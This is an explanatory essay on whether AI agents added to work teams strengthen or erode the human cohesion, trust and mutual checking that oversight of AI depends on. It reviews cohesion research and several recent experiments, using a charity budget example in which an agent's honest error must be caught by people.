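# Whether AI teammates strengthen or erode the human cohesion that oversight depends on

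## What team cohesion is and how human oversight could depend on it

Team cohesion is the liking for one another and shared commitment to the work that hold a team together. Psychologists have studied it since about 1950 in sports teams, military units and workplaces, mostly to find out whether close teams perform better. It now matters for AI oversight too, because capable AI agents work in small human teams whose members still have to catch errors, including the agents' errors. They do this partly by comparing notes, asking each other questions and objecting. An AI that changed how colleagues deal with each other could therefore improve or weaken their supervision of it.

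Suppose three people at a charity are preparing next year's budget with an AI agent. The agent reads the old accounts, drafts the income sheet and posts it in the team's shared channel with a short explanation. It has entered a $60,000 grant as income for the whole year, although the grant runs out in June. The entry looks plausible because the foundation has renewed the grant twice and the totals add up. The program manager reads the sheet, thinks the income looks a little high and vaguely remembers hearing that the foundation was changing its priorities. But the finance officer has seen the same message and raised no concerns, and the director wants the draft by noon.

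Several things must happen before anyone corrects the figure. The program manager has to decide that a vague unease is worth a colleague's time, and mention it where the finance officer will notice. The finance officer has to take the remark seriously, open the grant letter and check the dates. One of them needs the authority to change the sheet, or quick access to the director, who has it. Somebody also has to tell the agent, or the old figure will come back in the next draft. After the program manager half-notices the problem, nearly every step takes place between people, so cohesion might matter there.

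### AI teammates, AI tools and oversight

The agent in this example is an AI teammate because it has its own role in the team's shared work and conversation. If the finance officer had privately asked a chatbot to add up the grants and then pasted in the total, the chatbot would have been a tool, which one person operates and answers for. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish teammates from tools by their initiative and persistence. In their experiment, an agent named Alex Ivy joined the group chats of 17 student teams over five weeks. Software followed each conversation and triggered a message from the agent when, for instance, a group agreed very quickly or one member fell silent, so no student had to ask it anything. The designers limited it to roughly 30 percent of the turns so that it wouldn't crowd out the humans.

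Researchers do not all agree on what counts as a team. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies in which people worked toward a shared goal with a relatively autonomous agent, and excluded studies in which people merely used an AI-supported tool. It did count one person paired with one agent as a team. Such pairs make up much of the literature, but studies of them cannot show how an AI affects the ties between humans, because each pair includes only one human.

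Whether people regard the agent as a colleague is separate from what it does. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (Asiala and McCarthy, 2024), a review of questionnaires for research on such teams, describes a scale of "teammate-likeness" that measures, among other things, whether the machine seems to have good intentions and a mind. An agent can do a teammate's work and still score low on this scale. Some companies list AI agents on their organizational charts, but that alone reveals little about what the agents do.

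Oversight here means that people examine work, including an AI's work, and have the ability and authority to correct or stop it. A program manager who sees the wrong figure but cannot change it is not exercising oversight, and neither is a director who signs the budget unread. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for keeping agents under human supervision. One is accountability in fields such as healthcare and aviation, where a human must make the final decision. The other is that agents handle unfamiliar inputs badly and often lack knowledge that nobody has written down. In the grant example, the unwritten knowledge that would expose the error is something the program manager once overheard.

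### The components of cohesion

The social psychologist Leon Festinger described cohesion in 1950 as "the resultant forces which are acting on the members to stay in a group." He and two colleagues traced those forces to attraction between members, commitment to the group's task, and pride in belonging to the group. Some of his contemporaries thought the distinction unimportant, including Stanley Schachter, one of those two colleagues, who wrote in 1951 that greater cohesion had the same consequences whatever its source.

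Later evidence went against Schachter. *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance* (Mullen and Copper, 1995) is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It combined 66 tests, drawn from 49 papers, of whether more cohesive groups perform better, and found a small positive correlation of about 0.25. The correlation was stronger the more a study's questionnaire or experimental treatment concerned commitment to the task. How much it concerned liking or pride made no difference once Mullen and Copper statistically separated the effects of commitment, liking and pride. Pride may deserve another look, since *The team cohesion-performance relationship*, a larger meta-analysis from 2021, found it more predictive than expected. Most current research keeps just two components, social cohesion (liking) and task cohesion (shared commitment to the work).

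Task cohesion and social cohesion can work against each other. Asiala and McCarthy recount a 1988 experiment by Stephen Zaccaro and Charles Lowe, who induced high or low levels of each in groups doing a simple production task. Groups with high task cohesion produced more, while social cohesion had no apparent effect on output. Among groups with low social cohesion, those with high task cohesion liked their teammates less than those with low task cohesion. Asiala and McCarthy point out that the experiment had no neutral condition for comparison, and that members hardly needed one another to do the task, so liking had little chance to help. The second weakness matters a lot for oversight, because people may need one another to do it well. In the budget team, for example, the program manager's doubt is of little use until it is combined with the finance officer's grant letter.

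### Trust, psychological safety and shared mental models

Researchers distinguish several things that people often combine when they call a team "close". Salas, Sims and Burke (2005), in *Is there a "Big Five" in Teamwork?*, define mutual trust as the shared belief that members will do their jobs and protect each other's interests. Psychological safety, a term Nixon and colleagues take from the organizational psychologist Amy Edmondson, is the shared belief that members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting or pointing out an error, without being punished or humiliated. Shared mental models are matching understandings of the task and of who does what. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, explain that teams build these models through joint training, briefings and repeated work, and that the models let members anticipate one another without much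 talk.

A team can have some of these without the others. Suppose the charity's three employees are old friends who would hate to see the organization fail. They score high on both kinds of cohesion. But nobody contradicts the director, who takes corrections badly, and the other two each assume the other checks the grant dates, so the team lacks both psychological safety and a shared mental model. An airline crew whose members met an hour before takeoff may have hardly any personal bond, but they have a common checklist, clear roles and an explicit duty to challenge the captain.

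These differences also appear in data. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 65 studies of team cognition, which includes shared mental models, and treated it separately from motivational states, where researchers usually place cohesion. The two were related, but team cognition independently explained some of the differences in team performance. Even a good shared understanding may not be enough to oversee AI. Lou and colleagues argue that an agent able to revise its plans and goals as it works can leave people with a sense of shared awareness after they have effectively lost control. Their argument is theoretical, without new data, and concerns one person and one agent, but it is easy to imagine the same problem in a team. All three employees may agree on Monday how the agent will build the income sheet, and on Wednesday it switches to a different source file.

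### Mutual monitoring and voice

In the standard account of teamwork, members routinely keep track of one another's work. Salas and colleagues reviewed twenty years of research and more than 138 models of team effectiveness, and reduced them to five components: leadership, mutual performance monitoring, backup behavior, adaptability and team orientation. Mutual performance monitoring means that members follow each other's work closely enough to identify mistakes and lapses, then give feedback so the person can correct them. Members can do this only if they know how the job should be done. Backup behavior is the help that follows, such as taking over part of an overloaded colleague's work.

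Salas and colleagues add three mechanisms that link the five components: shared mental models, mutual trust and closed-loop communication. In closed-loop communication, the sender makes sure the other person has received and understood the message. A program manager who types "income looks high?" into a busy channel and never returns to it has not done this.

The list does not include cohesion by name. Team orientation, the belief that the team's goals come before one's own, is close to task cohesion, and one sign of mutual trust is that members willingly admit mistakes and accept feedback. Nothing in the list corresponds to members liking one another, so anyone who claims that friendly teams check better has to explain how friendliness improves checking, presumably by making trust or commitment more likely. The account also dates from 2005, and the teammates whose lapses members are supposed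 to notice are people, with habits and weak spots that colleagues learn over time.

Voice means raising a doubt, objecting or reporting an error. It is distinct from monitoring because people can notice something odd and keep quiet, as the program manager did. Some people also object often but read little. Psychological safety probably affects voice more than noticing, since noticing carries no social risk.

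### The causal chain

The claim that an AI teammate affects oversight by way of cohesion assumes a sequence of events:

1. An AI agent joins the team and takes over part of the work or the conversation.
2. The people change how they deal with each other. They may ask each other fewer questions, or have more time to talk, or pick up the agent's words and priorities.
3. Repeated over days or weeks, these changes loosen or tighten the team's cohesion.
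4. The change in cohesion alters how closely members monitor each other and the agent, and how readily they voice doubts.
5. The team catches fewer errors than before, or more.

AI may affect how people interact through displacement or spillover. Displacement occurs when the AI takes the place of exchanges that people would otherwise have had with one another, as when the program manager asks the agent about the grant and never calls the finance officer. Spillover occurs when using AI changes how people deal with each other outside their interactions with it. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), 97 people answered customer complaints with the help of a chatbot that wrote in either a warm or a formal style, and were then interviewed face to face. On average, each remark in the interviews shared 3.00 words with what the speaker's own chatbot had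 written, compared with 2.79 with what a chatbot of the other style had written for someone else. The effect is small but statistically significant, and it persisted after people stopped using the chatbot. This shows that AI can affect human conversation, but not that the effect extends to cohesion, let alone to catching errors.

Any step in this chain can fail even if the others hold. An AI agent might take over spreadsheets without changing how much colleagues talk. Colleagues might talk less about work but stay just as fond of each other. Members of a close team might monitor each other less because they trust each other, or they might voice every doubt but lack the authority to change the budget. Oversight can also weaken without any change in cohesion. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking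 for oneself. Another is social loafing, in which people put in less effort because others share the task. Both can happen in a team of good friends, so a drop in the number of errors caught does not prove that ties have weakened.

Good performance may also cause cohesion. Mullen and Copper found seven studies that measured both at more than one time. Early cohesion correlated with later performance at about 0.25, but early performance correlated with later cohesion at about 0.50. They advise caution because there were so few studies, but the pattern makes sense, since success makes people feel better about their team. *There is no "AI" in teams* (Carter, Paletz and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar loop in its model of AI-enabled teams, where a team's outputs become inputs to its next round of work. An AI that helped the charity finish its budgets early might therefore raise morale and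 cohesion scores even if nobody read the figures more carefully.

Most studies measure only one of the two links from AI teammates to cohesion and from cohesion to oversight, but the effect across both links can be much weaker than either one. Suppose that the presence of an AI teammate correlated with cohesion at 0.25, that cohesion correlated with errors caught at 0.25, and that nothing else connected the AI's presence to errors caught. The AI's presence would then correlate with errors caught at 0.25 times 0.25, or about 0.06. An experiment would need around 2,000 teams to have the customary 80 percent chance of detecting that effect. Nixon and colleagues had 17 teams, and Riedl and colleagues had 20 in their team experiment. Experiments of that size can detect large effects on conversation, but they could easily miss a real effect on oversight that works through cohesion alone.

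### How researchers measure cohesion

Researchers usually measure cohesion with a questionnaire. The most widely used one, the Group Environment Questionnaire of 1985, has 18 items and came out of research on sports teams. A ten-item revision for work teams asks members how far they agree with statements such as "Our team is united in trying to reach its goals for performance" (task cohesion) or "Our team members rarely party together" (social cohesion, scored in reverse). Asiala and McCarthy note that its questions suit people who work in the same place. A remote team could score low on social cohesion only because its members live in different cities.

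Questionnaire scores can also hide a split in the team, because researchers commonly average the members' answers. If two budget colleagues rate their team 5 out of 5 and the third rates it 2, the mean is 4, the same as for a team in which all three answer 4. The difference could be decisive for oversight, because the isolated member may be the one with the doubt. The 2021 meta-analysis found stronger links between cohesion and performance when questionnaire items were about the team rather than the respondent's own feelings, and about behavior rather than attitudes. Even with better wording, members who rate both their cohesion and their success may be reporting one general mood. In a study of student projects that Asiala and McCarthy describe, task cohesion predicted the students' own ratings of how well their group worked but did not strongly predict the grade.

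Message analysis measures cohesion without asking people questions. Nixon and colleagues ran the students' chats through software that computes the share of words in categories such as agreement, positive tone and social life. This method records what people do while they work and can track change from week to week, but it often can't tell whether a message is sincere. The software counts "Great, thanks!" as positive whether or not the writer opened the income sheet. Silence is harder still to interpret, because neither the program manager's unspoken doubt nor a phone call that settles the matter appears in the channel.

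Some researchers use pronouns to measure cohesion, on the theory that people who feel like a group say "we." In the team experiment of Riedl and colleagues, groups of three or four solved a puzzle over video while a voice assistant gave them helpful or unhelpful hints in a human or robotic voice. Groups with the unhelpful robotic assistant adopted the least of its vocabulary, yet their pronouns indicated the strongest cohesion. Riedl and colleagues suggest that these groups united against an obvious outsider. Shared language and social bonds may therefore move in opposite directions, though the experiment had only five groups in each condition. Pronoun counts also cannot show whom "we" includes. Someone who says "We should check this" may intend to help with the checking or may be politely leaving it to someone else.

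Whichever measure is used, the type of team matters. Among studies that measured cohesion, Mullen and Copper found a correlation with performance of about 0.27 in real groups and 0.16 in groups that researchers had assembled for the study. Strangers who meet for a 40-minute puzzle have few ties for an AI to damage. Cohesion scores also don't measure how many errors a team catches, so researchers studying oversight have to measure that separately, for instance by planting mistakes and seeing who finds them.

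### Four views

Researchers and managers tend to hold one of four positions on AI teammates. Some think AI teammates weaken ties because people bring them the questions, favors and small talk that used to connect them with each other. Others think AI strengthens teams by taking over drudgery, supplying missing expertise and making joint work more successful. They can point to *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble in which AI markedly improved performance. A third group, drawing heavily on Edmondson's studies of hospital teams, doubts that close teams are always better at checking work, and so thinks a change in cohesion could either strengthen or weaken oversight. A fourth group thinks the outcome depends mainly on whether the AI is presented as a colleague or as software, and on whether its job is to produce, to support or to challenge.

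## The case that AI teammates weaken ties between people

People who expect AI teammates to loosen human ties usually reason from displacement. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Small exchanges, such as questions, acknowledgements and favors, build and maintain the ties between colleagues.
2. An AI teammate takes over some of these exchanges.
3. People do not replace the contact they lose.
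4. So the ties between them weaken.

When the program manager in the charity's budget team asks the agent about the grant, the agent answers quickly. But the finance officer doesn't learn that the manager is uneasy about the income figure, and the two don't talk about anything else either.

### Small exchanges and the ties they build

Advocates of the first premise often describe conversations that start small and grow. Smashing Magazine's *The “Bug-Free” Workforce* (2026) lists a two-minute chat that turns into a whiteboard session, a quick question that exposes a basic misunderstanding, and an accessibility review that becomes mentoring. These are illustrations rather than data. Some research supports them. Psychologists have found that even trivial-seeming contact adds to people's happiness and sense of belonging, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness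 and Increases Social Interaction*. But much of that research concerns acquaintances and strangers in daily life rather than colleagues who have to finish work together.

The premise also fits social cohesion better than task cohesion. Thanks and small favors plausibly make colleagues like each other, but a shared deadline or mission can keep people committed to the work even if they seldom chat. An AI that displaced small talk might make teammates less close without making them less committed to the work.

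Displacement seems to be common. The blog post *Why AI-Empowered Teams Cooperate Less* describes a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which half of employees said they use AI instead of collaborating with colleagues. That figure covers AI use in general and doesn't show how often people do this. An AI teammate could displace more collaboration than a private chatbot does, because it sits in the team's conversation and may answer before a colleague can. It could also displace less, because if the program manager asks the agent a question in the shared channel, the finance officer can at least read it.

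### The rescue experiment

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, which Nia Nixon, Jaeyoon Choi and five colleagues published in July 2026, is the most direct test of how an AI teammate affects talk between humans. About 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, discussed in a text chat whether to send rescuers after a climber stranded near a summit with a storm coming. Partway through the 18-minute discussion, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings and set off without registering a route. The researchers compared 17 teams of three students with 16 teams of two students and an AI. They gave the AI the persona of a peer named Clever Lamarr and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model far weaker than the best available by late 2026.

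The researchers used Group Communication Analysis to measure how much team members took up each other's ideas. Software turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that messages about similar things get similar lists. It then compares each message with those that came shortly before. A student's responsivity is the average similarity between what that student writes and what the others have just written. A student's social impact is the average similarity between what the others write and what that student has just written. Suppose one student writes that the storm will ground the helicopter, and another answers that a team on foot could leave before the storm arrives. The answer raises the second student's responsivity and the first student's social impact. Changing the subject to the climber's recklessness would have raised neither by much.

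Students' average responsivity and social impact were both about a third lower in teams with an AI than in all-human teams, according to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), a blog post about the experiment. Responsivity was 0.065, against 0.098 in the all-human teams, and social impact was 0.068, against 0.099. These results are close to a single finding, because when one student responds to another, the response counts toward the other student's social impact.

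The scores measure shared subject matter, which is only part of what the displacement argument concerns. "Good point, thanks" would score low because it has almost no subject matter, even though such acknowledgements are supposed to build ties. A blunt "No, the helicopter can fly in that wind" would score well. The result may therefore matter more for oversight than for how much teammates like each other, because people who don't engage with what a colleague has just written are badly placed to correct it.

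The questionnaires came closer to measuring ties. Students in the AI teams rated their belonging (whether they felt valued, accepted and connected) at an average of 4.58, against 5.27 in the all-human teams. This difference was borderline statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Students in the AI teams also reported lower status, meaning a weaker sense that everyone had an equal voice and influence, and that difference remained significant after the correction.

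The AI talked the most in all 16 of its teams, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. The larger its share of a team's conversation, the less valued the students felt, with a correlation of -0.52. Because there were only 16 teams, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about -0.8. The consultant Graffius (2026) also points out in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* that the researchers didn't vary how much the AI talked. Two students with little to say to each other would leave more room for the AI, and might feel less valued for reasons unrelated to it.

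The gap between AI teams and all-human teams did not widen as the conversation went on, and the researchers concluded that the negative effect was immediate. This makes it hard to describe the result as erosion, since strangers have few ties to lose. The experiment suggests that an AI can change the kind of conversation that might have built ties.

### Two humans against three

The experiment changed two things at once, because the teams with an AI also had one fewer student. Each student had two human teammates in an all-human team but only one in a team with an AI, and it may be easier to feel accepted and connected with two peers than with one. Having fewer students could also have the opposite effect, because each student in a pair may feel more obliged to reply when no other student can.

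The researchers averaged their measures per student, but Graffius notes that this doesn't remove the difference in group size. The researchers could have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of group size by adding teams of two students without an AI and teams of three students with one. If adding an AI lowered responsivity in both pairs and trios, group size would no longer explain the result.

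SmarterArticles also reports that each student participated less in the AI teams, and presents this as striking because, with two students instead of three, each might be expected to fill more of the conversation. But Group Communication Analysis scores participation relative to an equal share of the conversation, so once the AI takes more than its third, the students' average score has to fall, however much they write.

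The responsivity scores may have a similar weakness. The usual formula averages over everyone else in the chat, and the analysis treated the AI as a full participant. A student's score could then combine responses to the other student with responses to the AI, and might fall because students ignored a repetitive AI. The AI's social impact was not significantly different from the students' own, which is some evidence against this. Separate scores for each pair of members would show whether students responded less to each other or only to the AI.

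### Earlier experiments on talk in teams

An earlier experiment by the same group at Irvine did not find the drop. In *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2026) had 179 students imagine they had crash-landed on the moon or in a freezing wilderness and rank 15 salvaged items by their value for survival. They compared 37 teams of three students with 37 teams of two students and an AI running on GPT-4. Average responsivity was 0.092 among students with an AI and 0.080 among students without one. Social impact was 0.09 with an AI and 0.08 without. Both differences ran opposite to the later result, but neither was statistically significant.

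The earlier experiment also compared teams of two humans with teams of three and did not detect a drop of a third, so having fewer humans does not reliably lower the scores. This bears on the main claim too, because the experiment had more than twice as many teams and should have detected such a drop if there had been one.

The difference in tasks might explain the disagreement. A ranking exercise takes everybody through the same 15 items, which keeps messages on common subjects whoever is writing, while a moral dilemma makes it easier for people to talk past each other. The AI's talkativeness alone can't explain the disagreement, because GPT-4 also dominated its teams, with repetitive messages nearly three times as long as the students'. The task explanation is speculative, and until someone runs both tasks with the same AI, the fall in responsivity is a result from one task.

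Choi and colleagues did find signs of a different kind of displacement. Once students realized which member was the AI, they increasingly treated it as a secretary, asking it to go over the list again, put the items in order or confirm a judgment. Without the AI, a student would have had to ask another student or do the work alone. The students also seemed to reason less for themselves and defer more to the AI.

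Yet students with an AI used more social language, which made up 12.6 percent of their words compared with 9.6 percent in the all-human teams. Some of this may have been politeness toward the AI, since word counts don't show whom a student was addressing. But in at least one team, the AI gave the humans something to laugh about together. When a student ended the discussion with "fire," slang for excellent, the AI explained that fire can't burn on the moon. Similarly, Riedl and colleagues found that an unhelpful, robotic assistant seemed to unite the humans around it.

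People also talked less with a supposed AI teammate in an experiment with a physical task. For *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) had teams of three steer a simulated spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. Each member controlled one kind of movement and saw only part of the surroundings. In 12 teams, participants believed the third member was an AI named Alice, which an expert experimenter secretly controlled. These teams spoke less often and for shorter periods than the 10 teams of three participants. Alice talked more than either human, so the humans themselves accounted for even less of the talk. As the task got harder, the all-human teams talked slightly more, while the teams with Alice talked less.

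The teams with Alice may have talked less because Alice's operator knew the task well and needed fewer instructions than a beginner would. But if they talked less because they worked together more smoothly, they should have steered through at least as many rings as the other teams, and they steered through fewer. A more serious weakness is that Qin and colleagues ran the two kinds of team in separate phases, so other differences between the phases may have contributed. Teammates who talk less while steering a spacecraft also don't necessarily like each other less.

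### Whether people replace the lost contact

The third premise can fail even if the first two are true. If an agent saves the program manager an hour a week, the manager might spend some of it on a longer lunch with the finance officer. AI would then change what colleagues talk about without reducing how much they talk.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users, 84 percent of whom used it mostly for productivity, to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. People on the longer break reported more in-person interactions, with an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, and slightly more social support. Their loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than in the one-day group. If AI had been freeing up time for other people, the longer break should have reduced social contact. Working time showed no significant change, so the extra contact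 did not seem to come from working less.

When people on the longer break described how their social lives had changed, 7.7 percent of responses mentioned turning to friends, family or colleagues for something they would otherwise have taken to an AI. This is direct evidence that AI had displaced some contact with people, but 42 percent reported little or no change. Most people's questions to ChatGPT may have been ones they would otherwise have looked up or never asked.

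The effect on loneliness in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) is small. The experiment could reliably detect only effects about three times that size or larger. The main analysis also departed from the preregistered plan, though the planned analysis gave similar estimates. Participants knew they were giving up AI, and some may have made a point of seeing people.

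It is more puzzling that loneliness was still lower two weeks after the break ended. By then people could use AI again, and the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference in use between the groups. If everyday AI use replaces time with other people, we would expect loneliness to start rising again. Perhaps participants kept some habits from the break, such as calling a friend for advice. Or perhaps the break helped in some way that had little to do with asking people the questions they would otherwise have asked AI.

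Zhao and colleagues studied individuals giving up a tool and did not measure cohesion in work teams. Still, their experiment is the best evidence for the third premise, because random assignment rules out the explanation that lonelier people use more AI. It is also evidence against the idea that people automatically spend the time AI saves them with each other.

In the five-week study by Nixon and colleagues, students' replies to the agent contained less agreement, less social language and fewer exclamations than their replies to each other. When people take a question to an agent instead of a colleague, some of the friendliness that would have come with it probably disappears rather than being redirected to the agent.

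### Surveys of trust at work

The workplace evidence that AI teammates weaken ties between people comes mostly from surveys. Kate Niederhoffer, Kristina Rapuano, Alex Liebscher, Alexi Robichaux and Jeffrey Hancock surveyed more than a thousand desk workers in 20 industries for *Team Dynamics Weaken When Employees Turn to AI Instead of Colleagues*, published in *Harvard Business Review* in October 2026. According to *AI can weaken relationships between people*, Werdmuller's (2026) commentary on the article, trust and coordination were at least 20 percent lower when workers turned to AI instead of a teammate.

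Niederhoffer is chief scientist at BetterUp, which sells coaching and stands to gain if employers worry about relationships at work. That is a good reason for other researchers to repeat the survey. But Cisco, a networking company with different interests, has reported something similar. In January 2026 it found that its most active AI users trusted their teams less than occasional users did, according to *AI Is Making the Workplace More Productive — and Less Social* (2026). Cisco suggested this was because heavy users spent more time alone.

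Both findings are correlations, and weak ties may well come before the AI use. People whose colleagues are slow, unfriendly or overloaded have a good reason to ask an AI. Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *AI can weaken relationships between people*, recalls that when a manager suggested a colleague help with some coding and server work, the colleague replied, "Just use Claude." A survey a month later would have found someone who relied on AI and had little faith in the team, but the colleague's unwillingness to help had caused both.

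Other causes could produce the same pattern. A heavy workload could make people use more AI and make them irritable with each other. Remote work could increase AI use and reduce trust. If the same person reports both AI use and the state of the team, someone fed up with the job may give gloomy answers to every question.

Surveying the same workers every month would help separate these explanations by showing whether trust falls after AI use rises, or AI use rises after trust falls. Both might happen, with weak teams turning to AI and becoming weaker. A company could get stronger evidence by giving an agent to its teams in random order over a year and measuring every team's cohesion throughout. For now, the randomized break from ChatGPT makes it likely that AI use causes some of the difference in human contact. But the effect of that break was small, so a difference of 20 percent or more in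 a survey probably has other causes as well.

These surveys also concern AI use in general, most of which is presumably private. Field evidence on agents that join a team's conversation is mostly qualitative so far. For example, *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri et al., 2026) describes how an agent at a large technology company disrupted the unspoken rules by which people worked together.

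### Exchanges that nobody misses

Even if contact declines, the team may not be worse off. Many questions between colleagues are interruptions that break the concentration of the person who answers. Downes remarks that people don't always have the time or inclination to help with someone else's project, and that a team can be a way of getting members to put their own projects aside. On this view, AI mostly takes over exchanges that people were only tolerating. A finance officer who no longer gets ten requests a week for help with spreadsheet formulas may even be more patient with the few that still come.

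An exploratory analysis of the break from ChatGPT offers some support for this. Zhao and colleagues estimated that greater satisfaction with social interactions accounted for about twice as much of the fall in loneliness as more time spent socializing did. If the quality of interactions matters more than their quantity, losing a few irritating exchanges should do little harm.

But people consistently underestimate how much they will enjoy talking to someone, as Niederhoffer and her coauthors point out in a passage that Werdmuller quotes. Employees who say they don't miss their colleagues' questions may be making the same mistake.

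Researchers could get better data by starting before an agent arrives. They could sample the questions colleagues ask each other and have the asker and the answerer separately rate whether each was worth the time. They could also record whether the conversation moved on to other topics, whether the answerer later got a favor in return, and whether the exchange changed the work. Then they could add the agent to randomly chosen teams and see which questions disappear. If those teams lose mainly formula questions that both people rated poorly, and cohesion holds up, the objection is right. If questions that used to start longer conversations or expose mistakes disappear just as quickly, and cohesion falls, the displacement argument is right.

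A team that hopes to send only its unimportant questions to an agent can find it hard to tell in advance which ones those are. Someone who hadn't heard that a foundation was changing its priorities would think "When does the grant end?" was just something to look up. Suppose colleagues ask each other 40 factual questions a week, and one in 20 exposes a misunderstanding. If 30 of the 40 go to an agent, regardless of their importance, the team loses one or two useful conversations a week and probably doesn't notice.

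## The case that AI teammates strengthen teams

People who expect AI teammates to strengthen teams argue that an agent makes better exchanges possible, even if some exchanges disappear. It can help specialists understand each other's work. It can take over scheduling, reminders and status reports, which leaves people with more patience for each other. It can also steer a conversation so that quiet members get heard.

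All of this would help the charity's budget team. The program manager, who has never learned how accountants treat grants, could ask the agent when the full $60,000 would count as income. The finance officer might be in a better mood when the manager called if the agent had taken over chasing colleagues for receipts. If the agent noticed that the manager had said nothing, it could ask for an opinion before the director signed the draft. People have to understand a job to check it, so an agent that explained the job could improve oversight even if nobody on the team felt any closer.

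### Specialists who can follow each other's work

The best-known evidence comes from *The Cybernetic Teammate*, which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues published in *Organization Science* in June 2026. In 2024 they ran one-day online workshops at Procter & Gamble, where 791 employees developed ideas for real problems in their own business units, such as baby care and grooming. Each person worked either alone or in a pair, and either with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then scored the quality of the proposals without knowing which ones had involved AI.

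Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. AI clearly helped individuals, but whether it helped teams is less clear, because the difference between pairs with and without AI was not statistically significant.

The results on expertise fit the first mechanism better. When people worked alone without AI, technical staff proposed mostly technical ideas and commercial staff mostly commercial ones, but this difference disappeared with AI. Proposals from pairs without AI fell into two clusters, one technical and one commercial, perhaps because the more influential member had prevailed. Those from pairs with AI formed a single broad group. AI also helped employees who rarely developed products. Without it, a pair of them did hardly better than one alone, but one of them with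 AI did about as well as a pair that included an experienced colleague.

A commercial employee who can write a technically sensible proposal may also be able to read a technical colleague's proposal critically. But the AI wrote more than three-quarters of the sentences in many proposals, so it may have balanced the technical and commercial ideas without either specialist learning anything.

The workshop also included a small test of judgment, in which everyone generated five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50 percent of the time, compared with roughly 37 percent for people with AI and 20 percent for random choice. The quality gap between the best and worst ideas was about the same in every condition, so AI doesn't seem to have made the choice harder by making the ideas more alike. The researchers suggest that the AI's praise made people less critical,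 or that people understood ideas less deeply when an AI had helped write them. They describe the human pairs' advantage as small, and the AI's ideas were good enough to outweigh it. But AI helped only with producing good ideas, and oversight depends more on picking out weak ones.

### Feelings during a task

Participants rated their enthusiasm, energy and excitement before and after the task. The increase in these feelings was 0.27 standard deviations larger in pairs without AI than in people working alone without AI, 0.46 larger in individuals with AI and 0.64 larger in pairs with AI. Anxiety, frustration and distress fell among AI users, but the result for pairs was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for seniority, experience and similar differences.

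This is good news about how people experience working with AI, but it doesn't measure cohesion, because none of the six feelings is about the other person. People who worked alone with AI had no human teammate to feel close to, yet they reported a larger rise in positive feelings than members of human pairs did. The members of each pair also barely knew each other and worked together for only a day.

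Mullen and Copper's results suggest that early success brings teams closer. If so, excitement could still turn into cohesion later, but the workshop was too short to show this. The researchers also warn that less friction may do harm, because disagreement can lead people to better ideas. It can also lead them to errors.

### The second person is also a second checker

One person with AI matched two people without it, so a company has an obvious reason to move the second person to other work. The researchers roughly estimate that 60 percent of AI's benefit to individuals comes from doing what a human teammate would otherwise have done.

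But the experts scored only finished proposals, which doesn't measure how the second person in a pair checks the first. If the charity's director let the program manager and the agent prepare the budget without the finance officer, the income sheet might look just as good to an outside reader. But nobody preparing it would have seen the grant letter, so oversight would be weaker even if the colleagues liked each other as much as before.

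The experiment offers one argument for keeping the second person. About 15 percent of proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 6 percent from people working alone without AI. Individuals with AI did only slightly better than those without it, though their difference from pairs with AI narrowly missed statistical significance. A company that wants a few outstanding ideas might therefore keep its pairs, but a charity that wants a correct budget can't infer much from the result, because people with excellent ideas can still make careless mistakes.

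### Coordination and goodwill

Some evidence for the second mechanism comes from software development. In the review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) report that developers who adopt AI spend less time on project management and coordination and more on core technical work. They also report that traditional companies often change little about how they organize work, even when individual workers become more productive.

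The effect of less coordination on goodwill is unclear. Colleagues who no longer nag each other about deadlines may get along better. But the review also describes the developers' work as more autonomous, which could mean that they deal with each other less. That would be displacement, and advocates of the opposite view could cite the same finding. The developers put the time they saved into technical work, and there is no sign that they spent it on one another.

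Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also find that teams with stronger internal relationships benefit more from AI. A manager who sees that a company's closest teams do best with their agents might therefore conclude that the agents brought those teams together, when they were already close.

A much larger experiment shows how communication changes when one partner is an AI. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) gave 2,234 people 40 minutes to make online ads for a think tank, each working with either another person or an AI agent. The agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but couldn't submit the finished ads. Nobody told participants which they were working with, though nearly 95 percent of those with an AI guessed correctly.

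People with an AI partner produced 50 percent more ads per worker than people in human pairs, but the human pairs produced more ads per team because each had two workers. The ads made with AI had better text and worse images. When Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, the two kinds performed about equally well.

People with an AI partner sent 62 percent more messages than people with a human partner. The share of messages about the task was 25 percent higher, and the share of social and emotional messages was 18 percent lower. Human partners apologized for stepping away to get coffee and told each other not to worry, while people with an AI partner mostly gave instructions. Human pairs that talked more socially made more ads, while people who did so with an AI partner made fewer. These are correlations, but they suggest that friendly talk between people helps their work.

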